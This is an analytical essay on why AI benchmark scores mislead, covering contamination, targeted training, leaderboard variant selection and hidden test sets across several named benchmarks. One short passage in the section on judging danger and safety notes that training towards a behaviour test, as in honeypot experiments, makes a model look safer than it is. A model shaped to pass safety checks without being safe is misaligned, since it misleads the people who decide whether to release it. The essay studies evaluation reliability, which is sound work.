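| Cause | Public items | Private split | Reworded items | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | High | Lower | Lower if the model memorised the wording, high if it learned the answers | Lower |
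| Adaptive overfitting | High | Slightly lower | High or slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Distribution targeting | High | High | High, unless rewording removes the familiar style | Lower if the gain does not transfer |
| Broad ability | High | High | High | High |

A large drop on a well-matched private split is good evidence of contamination. A small drop could come from adaptive overfitting, light contamination or a slight mismatch between the sets. A contaminated model may show no drop if it is strong enough to have solved the items anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models on GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept only its largest model's data clean.

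If a model does well on every benchmark except the control, its developer may have targeted the others, but the Phi-2 result shows that a difference in format can produce the same pattern. Soft contamination is another possible explanation, since it can also raise scores on unseen items, as it did for Olmo 3 on MuSR.

A drop in score on reworded items is particularly hard to interpret without a private split, because contamination and targeting can both cause it. Targeting had this effect when models trained on imitations of GSM8K did worse on Factory-GSM. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* lists failure on altered items as a sign of targeting, but contamination can cause that too. The paper also lists exact recitation as a sign of contamination, and recitation is good evidence of it.

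High scores on every test usually indicate broad ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension of general capability dominates the variation in benchmark scores, because models tend to improve on many tests at once. But a developer would also get the same four high scores by training towards both the benchmark and its control, or if practice on the benchmark had taught the model the wider skill.

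## What has happened on benchmarks with hidden tests or live voting?

The organisers of a benchmark often know what a developer saw before the test, while an outside auditor can only guess. Some organisers also hold questions that no developer has seen. Public records show what happened on five well-known benchmarks, which differ in how much of the test developers can see.

| Benchmark | What developers can see | What stays hidden |
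|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Every task, test and solution | Nothing |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI can see most problems and solutions | A holdout set |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | A private set |
| Chatbot Arena | Past conversations with their own models | Future users' questions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 110 games |

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software by running tests on each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons the company decided to drop it. Contamination is hard to avoid because the tasks, the software and the accepted fixes are all public.

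The other is faulty marking. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 16% of all tasks) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that always wrote correct code, but had no information about the tests, might therefore score only about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so it was already near that limit. A model could exceed the limit by learning what the faulty tests required from contaminated training data.

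Developers can also target this benchmark without using its tasks. They can take other software projects, break working code and train a model to repair it so that the tests pass. Neither of OpenAI's reasons concerns this kind of training, so its decision is evidence of contamination and bad tests, but not evidence for or against distribution targeting.

Tessl reports that OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial code. Hiding some of the code makes contamination less likely but does not make the marking more accurate. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken too.

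### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems written for the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems then learned that OpenAI had paid for them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

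OpenAI's access to the problems does not prove that it used them, and the company denied that they had guided the development of o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately. But he added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still in development, The Decoder reported. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore check the record for contamination when the company announced it.

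The holdout set, which Epoch AI planned to contain 50 problems, can reveal only a large gap between scores on hidden and visible problems. If a model solves a quarter of the problems in each part, the difference between its scores on 50 hidden problems and 250 visible ones has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so a gap would have to exceed about 13 points to stand out from chance.

Access to the problems also makes it easier to train towards the benchmark. A developer who has read 250 problems knows their style and difficulty, and can commission or generate more of the same kind. The holdout would not reveal training on problems that share only the benchmark's general style. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on such problems.

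A developer could also misreport a score. Epoch AI checked for this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by rerunning one model from each of eight developers. The published scores differed from its own by between −2.7 and +2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This suggests that the developers reported these scores honestly, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because the GPQA questions are public and a model trained on them would score just as well when Epoch AI ran it.

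### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. They accepted a question only if leading models of the time got it wrong. They published some of the questions and kept others private. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the private questions as a check on overfitting.

That filter made the first scores a little too low as a measure of what those models could do, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time may have failed it on the day of the screening. The best model in the original paper scored 8%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in November 2026. The filter can account for only a small part of that 66-point rise.

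A public question can also lose its value if models can find the answer through web search. The *Humanity's Last Exam* team looked for questions that a model got right with search tools and wrong without them, then removed those whose answers were easy to find online, along with questions that had confirmed errors. Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that scores on the final 2,500 questions were similar to those on the earlier version. So in April 2025, easily searchable questions were not inflating the results much. That check does not cover models trained since then, whose training data is more likely to include the questions and discussions of them.

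Other researchers later found that some of the remaining questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. In 2026 the makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in an independent test by Artificial Analysis that October. Cleaner questions make the marking fairer, but measuring contamination still requires comparing scores on the public and private questions.

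### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(model *i* beats model *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

The Arena score is a rescaled logarithm of this strength. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

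New questions arrive every day, so developers cannot memorise the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some developers could still inflate their scores. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard under false names from January to March 2025. Developers saw each variant's score and could publish only the best.

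Choosing the best variant can raise a score in two ways, the first of which is luck. In November 2026, a model with about 4,300 votes had a 95% interval of ±10 points, which implies a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes. With that standard error, if a provider tests 50 identical models, the highest-scoring one will be about 14 points too high on average. With 27 models, it will be about 12 points too high. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

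The other is real differences between the variants, about which the two sides disagreed sharply. Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose variants vary in quality. They give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which cannot both be right. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions of one model, while only 45 points separated first place from thirtieth on the leaderboard in November 2026.

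Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference was noise, but a provider that is allowed to discard the lower score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That 38-point difference is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

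Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping providers find their best model is good. Luck widens the sampling gap, but fresh votes after release remove it. A real preference among Arena's voters remains after fresh votes, and it becomes a transfer gap if the same version is no better at what other people need.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 is a confirmed case of a developer tailoring a model to voters' preferences. The version on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the one Meta released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena team said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta described the version as "optimized for conversationality", according to AiNews.

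The Arena team published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. The Arena team then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The customised version may have been more pleasant to talk to, but people reading the leaderboard could not get the model that earned the score. It is also unclear whether Meta used Arena conversations to customise the model, so the case shows that Meta optimised for the kind of judgement Arena collects, but not that it trained on Arena's data.

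### Training on Arena conversations

Providers receive such data when Arena sends users' questions to models through the providers' own servers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Users also repeat one another's questions, so training on one month's questions is good practice for the next month's. Of the questions that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

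To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same settings but different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as judge. The table shows, in percent, how often GPT-4o preferred each version's answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B, and each version's accuracy on MMLU.

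| Arena data in the training mix | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU accuracy fell slightly, so the transfer ratio was about zero. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains do not carry over to wider ability. But MMLU is a weak test of wider ability here, because nobody would expect brief training on conversations to teach a model more facts. Requests from users of another service would have been a better test of whether the model had become a better assistant.

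Arena's main objection was that ArenaHard, unlike the live leaderboard, uses fixed questions and has a language model do the voting. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models can fail to hold for a model trained towards the test, so we can't infer from a 26-point gain on ArenaHard how much the model would gain on the live leaderboard. Some Arena questions in the training data may also have matched ArenaHard questions, since users often repeat questions. The experiment is good evidence that training on such data can greatly improve results on similar questions. The researchers' claim that leading companies use the data this way is a plausible inference.

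Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a provider to confirm in writing that it will release the same version it tested. If Arena collected a model's votes before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This deals with the luck in choosing the best of many variants. Providers may still test several variants and withdraw them, though Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores. Arena also still gives providers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

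A model's rank can depend heavily on what people vote about. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's results for 16 to 22 November, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the general leaderboard with 1527 points. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, but Fable was first on the separate leaderboards for building web pages and for agent tasks. The general ranking would have misled a customer who wanted a programming agent, even if no developer had trained towards any leaderboard.

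### ARC-AGI and generated puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of tests by François Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, which was supposed to make preparation impossible.

The organisers divide the puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. The organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, with some risk of a leak. They reserve the fully private set for the competition, where entrants' programs must solve the puzzles without an internet connection. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in each of the two hidden sets.

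Developers have openly trained on puzzles of this kind. According to an announcement by Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI's o3 trained on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The rules allowed this training, since the organisers publish the training set for that purpose. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and scored 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. o3 and NVARC's system were both scored on hidden puzzles, so they had learned something that worked on puzzles they had not seen.

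The organisers suspect that commercial developers have gone much further. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how it could be done.

1. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions, which is easy because each puzzle has a definite answer.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and starts again.

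Millions of such puzzles could cover the possible rules so densely that the hidden ones would contain little that was new. Scores on the private set would not reveal this because its puzzles resemble the public ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) state that this kind of overfitting is happening, "accidentally or intentionally", but that they cannot tell which or measure how much it helps.

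Their evidence is a line of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the organisers' prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The pairing is arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. But the public puzzles and programs for solving them have been online for years, and any large collection of web text would include them. The remark does not show that Google generated puzzles, or that the exposure raised the score.

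Exposure alone doesn't seem to be enough, either. The Foundation reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without a reasoning stage. Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have a real ability to adapt to new puzzles, and think that familiarity with the format adds to it.

### A hidden set that differs from the public one

The Foundation responded by making the hidden items unlike the public ones. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and must discover the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers compared the length of a single program that solves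 two games with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the single program was at most half as long, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on efficiency. If a person takes *h* actions to complete a level and the model takes *a*, the model's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. For example, a model scores 1% if it takes 100 actions to complete a level that a person completes in 10.

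The hidden games are harder by design, so a lower score on them is no longer a sign of contamination. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but the drop is weak evidence of overfitting.

The Foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues' 99% on the public games should also be interpreted with care. They used a *harness*, software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory and tools. They ran one model on every game, reran the games where it scored below 80 with a second model, and kept the higher score.

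The Foundation also distinguishes *task-specific* overfitting, which is preparing for the particular public games, from *domain-specific* overfitting, which is preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on many synthetic lookalikes. Domain-specific overfitting is a form of distribution targeting. The official leaderboard is meant to discount both kinds, but the organisers can control only the harness and can't see what a company trained its model on.

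In an early trial, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness transferred to one unseen game but not the other. The TR87 result doesn't fit the Foundation's conclusion that performance on familiar games does not translate to unfamiliar ones.

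### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

Scores on the semi-private games rose extremely quickly.

| Model | Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at release, March 2026 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test, July 2026 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own memory features | 99.9 |

In December, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with its provider's memory features, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported.

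Part of the rise came from the way the organisers ran the test. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at simple games when it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness did not retain the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. Retaining it, and letting the model condense a long history, tripled the score, so the original result had understated what the model could do. ARC Prize now reports results both with its standard harness and with the provider's features.

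GPT-6 Astra's result is also the clearest case here of a hidden set showing no score inflation. The model completed almost every hidden game, which it couldn't have done by memorising the public ones. The only remaining contamination risk is that the semi-private games leaked, since OpenAI's servers handled them when ARC Prize tested earlier models, and the Foundation considers that risk small.

Targeting is harder to rule out. The hidden games have new mechanics, but they share the public games' grid, actions and level structure, and a company could generate thousands of games in that format. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes behaviour that looks like real discovery. The model recorded each game's objects and rules in a compact notation of its own, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a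 separate trial with programming tools, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added code for combat and for moving guards as it met them.

With the provider's memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which fits either explanation. The Foundation had warned that dense training on lookalikes would reduce a model's need to adapt during the test, and a model trained that way might score well with little reasoning. A very capable model might also solve the games without much deliberation. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but not as artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

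The competition offers better evidence than the commercial results because its winners must publish their solutions. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition, and the best reached 91.25%, compared with 24% a year earlier. The winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Other researchers can now retrain these systems without any synthetic puzzles or games they used and measure how much of the score depended on that data.

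## Is training towards a benchmark a distortion or real progress?

If someone retrained one of these winning systems without its synthetic puzzles and it lost most of its score, people would still disagree about what that meant. The ARC Prize Foundation would call the lost points overfitting. A developer could reply that the purpose of training is to teach a model to solve puzzles. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are closer to the developer, since they treat this kind of training as acceptable, or at least impossible to prevent.

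### Training at altitude

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training towards a benchmark to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics, which took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the results were controversial. The organisers still let everyone train at altitude, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The researchers conclude that competitors will always prepare for the conditions they expect, and that it may be foolish to try to stop them.

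They argue partly on practical grounds that nobody could enforce a ban, because outsiders can't reliably detect what a model trained on. Blaming developers for what outsiders do find could also backfire. Spiesberger and colleagues could find contamination in Olmo 3 only because its developers had published their data, and they warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would discourage others from being as open.

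A language model first learns to predict text, but its users want it to answer questions and solve problems. A lot of legitimate development consists of getting it to do these things, and developers can hardly do that without knowing which tasks matter.

Raw scores may still be unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would allow training towards the benchmark and then correct for it by giving every model the same preparation. The Olympic comparison is also incomplete, because nobody needed to infer anything from a medal in Mexico City except who ran fastest there, whereas people usually want to infer from a benchmark score how well a model will perform elsewhere. Training towards a benchmark does not always improve that performance.

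### Putting every common task in the training data

A second defence is that even if models generalise poorly, this doesn't matter much. Developers can try to bring all common tasks into the training distribution, so that users seldom ask for anything unfamiliar. Language models are already very useful, which suggests that this may be good enough even if their generalisation is largely shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a fundamental objection to their own project, and trace it to Chollet, Patel and Sutton, and earlier work by Leech, who also worked on the soft contamination study.

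In the hundred-skill example, if practice on the tested skills doesn't improve the others, training towards a benchmark that covers 10 skills has a transfer ratio of 0.1. The ratio rises to 0.9 if the benchmark covers 90 skills, and to 1 if it covers all 100. Broad coverage can therefore replace generalisation, but the developer has to train each skill separately.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection as valid but give two replies. The first is that the usual theory of held-out testing assumes a strict separation between training and test data, so anyone who abandons that assumption should say so. They also doubt that filling in the gaps between familiar examples, however well a model does it, amounts in practice to handling unfamiliar ones. A new disease or a programming language released next year can't be in today's training data, and people may need the most help with such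 things.

The critics mainly object to how people interpret scores. A person who can solve competition mathematics problems can usually do a good deal of other mathematics too, and readers tend to assume the same of a model. That assumption is less reliable when developers have trained the model towards the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless describe benchmark gains as confounded and partly shallow, not illusory. They worry that people will misread their results as "debunking" AI and become complacent.

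The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that developers do nothing wrong by training towards a benchmark, but their results also show that this training misleads people who compare models. How badly it misleads someone, and in which direction, depends on what they use the score for.

### Choosing a model for the tested task

Training towards a benchmark doesn't bias the score for a customer whose task is the one in the benchmark. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 LLM-generated questions about whether an event would happen before a given date. The model's score on new questions from a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally better than the leading general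 models in the comparison. On this scale, answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

This is distribution targeting, and it is useful to someone who needs answers to such questions. The size of the gain is less certain because the training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025 and the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, so some training questions may have revealed events that the test asked about. Imitating test questions also doesn't always help. *Curating the Future*, a 2026 paper on training models to forecast, reports that training directly on questions generated from news stories made performance worse, and that the questions became useful only after careful selection.

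For a customer who plans to train the model further, though, the published score understates how well a model could do if it has had little training on the kind of task the benchmark tests. Such models improve the most with that training, as the Pythia models did on MMLU.

### Comparing developers

A comparison between developers is distorted when one has targeted the benchmark more than the other. The error is the difference between the inflation in their scores, which the earlier formula gives as the benchmark gain multiplied by one minus the transfer ratio. Suppose practice raised model A's score by 20 points and model B's by 4, with a transfer ratio of 0.25 for both. A's score is inflated by 15 points and B's by 3, so the benchmark overstates A's lead by 12. If A is 10 points ahead on the benchmark, B is 2 points better at the target tasks.

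A comparison between two models is biased towards the one whose score is more inflated. If both scores are inflated by the same amount, the gap between them is still correct, which is what equal preparation is meant to achieve.

### Forecasting progress

Someone who extrapolates a trend needs to know how inflation changes over time. If every year's best score is inflated by 10 points, the scores are too high but the rate of progress is right. If inflation grows from 0 to 10 points over two years, the trend overstates progress by 5 points a year. Once inflation stops growing, scores will rise more slowly even if real progress continues at the same pace.

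Forecasts from small models can instead make an ability seem further away than it is, because a small model without practice may score at chance on a test that a slightly larger or better-prepared model can do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest making such forecasts from models that have all had the same task-specific training, and say this might be preferable for some purposes, including safety.

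Recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, meaning one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Inflated benchmark scores push forecasts up, so they were not the main cause of this error.

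### Judging danger and safety

Tests of dangerous abilities and tests of good behaviour have opposite biases. If a developer has trained a model on problems like those in a hacking test, for example, a high score may exaggerate the danger. This could lead to needless restrictions, but it errs on the side of caution. A low score from a model that has had no practice is more worrying, because a small amount of training might bring out the ability, and anyone who can download the model can provide that training.

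Training towards a test of good behaviour makes a model look safer than it is, as in Anthropic's honeypot experiments. Someone who relies on the result may release an unsafe model, so a good result after such training deserves more suspicion than a high score on an ability test.

### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which would be unlikely if each developer targeted a few favourite benchmarks and the gains didn't transfer. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories, although Epoch AI's description of its method reverses those two figures.

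These correlations arise partly because models have improved over time. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks whose results span many years tend to agree. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* found much weaker agreement among models of similar size.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, go further and put all models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model *m* has a capability *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*_b and a slope α_b, which reflects how widely its items vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

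score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then checked the resulting capability numbers against time horizons measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The capability number explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

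A combined scale is harder to inflate than a single benchmark. If a developer targets one test, the model's score on that test will be higher than its other results predict. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They regard this as weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities.

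But training towards all the tests at once will raise the model's capability number without any such mismatch. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method. The index measures a propensity to score highly across benchmarks, which is related to ability but not identical. Epoch AI notes that the index can also understate ability, since a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

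Epoch AI found a dominant dimension of general capability, a weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures about half of the variation in the data, and considers two explanations for it. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

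The second defence of targeting is in effect a plan for succeeding in the contingent world. Progress there could continue in every area, but only while developers could afford the data and computing power for each improvement. Whether to call the result general intelligence is partly a matter of definition. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use the term for correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities. Correlations between models' scores don't settle whether the term applies, because a company with enough money can buy improvements in many separate skills at the same time.

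Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, much smaller dimension of the scores. Models at one end of this dimension were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five most extreme were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If the deep explanation is right, scores on that benchmark should follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual.

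### Forecasting real events

A question about a future event has no answer yet that could leak into training data. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the same real events. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 contest, the first time an AI had won the Cup.

The exact order depends partly on chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says there are about fifty questions a season and that the outcome involves "a heavy dose of luck". *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the standings for 20 August, in which people still held second and third place.

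But other comparisons show that the win was not a fluke. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models had likely tied with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on another forecasting test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was about 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so only the best systems have caught up.

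Entrants may have trained on similar questions, as Mantic did in its experiment. The result would still be real, because predicting events is useful in itself, but it wouldn't show how well the skill transfers to other kinds of forecasting. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question asks, for example, how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election.

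The Cup also tests whole systems, which typically combine a general model with software for research and calculation. Mantic's results up to autumn 2025 came from models it had not fine-tuned. A high place in the Cup is therefore not evidence that the underlying model's score on GPQA or SWE-bench is free of inflation.

### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code.

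The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the logic.

No developer could have put this proof in the training data, because nobody had one. Anthropic may well have trained Claude on large amounts of mathematics written in Lean, but practice on solved problems would not have supplied the missing argument, so Alpöge and Claude had to find it. This is strong evidence that AI systems can do more than reproduce what they have seen.

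A benchmark score measures how often a model succeeds on a population of problems under fixed conditions. The proof described in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) is a single success on a problem that an expert chose. The paper cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over several months. The same report contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results depended less on human guidance, but we can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

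The proof makes it much less plausible that high scores in mathematics come entirely from targeting. It cannot show whether a 5-point lead on a particular mathematics benchmark reflects better reasoning or more practice, and it is not evidence about scores in law or medicine.

Evidence about a model's weaknesses can also go out of date quickly. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, Claude models were relatively weak at advanced mathematics, and a year later one of them helped prove the field's most famous conjecture. Anthropic may have invested heavily in mathematics in the meantime, as the contingent explanation would suggest, or the models may have become better at mathematics as part of a general improvement.

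## Which protocols would make benchmark scores informative again?

Most proposals for repairing benchmark scores address only one of the two gaps. Keeping test items away from developers narrows the sampling gap, while testing a model on different kinds of problem exposes the transfer gap. Both approaches require comparing two scores, and most benchmarks have too few items to detect anything but a large difference between them.

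### How many items does a comparison need?

Miller gives a formula for choosing the number of items before running a test. Adapted to one model taking two independent tests of *n* items each, with an accuracy of about *p* on both, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

Here δ is the difference the comparison should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. For a 3-point difference at 70% accuracy, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0009, about 3,660 items in each test. Solving for δ instead gives the smallest difference that tests of a given size can reliably detect.

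| Items in each test | Detectable difference at 70% accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 164 (the size of HumanEval) | 14.2 |
| 500 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 |
| 3,660 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 |

A benchmark with 500 public items and 500 private ones would miss a sampling gap of 5 points more often than not. Adding private items has a limited benefit because the score on the 500 public items is also uncertain. Even with unlimited private items, the smallest gap that could be reliably detected would be 5.7 points.

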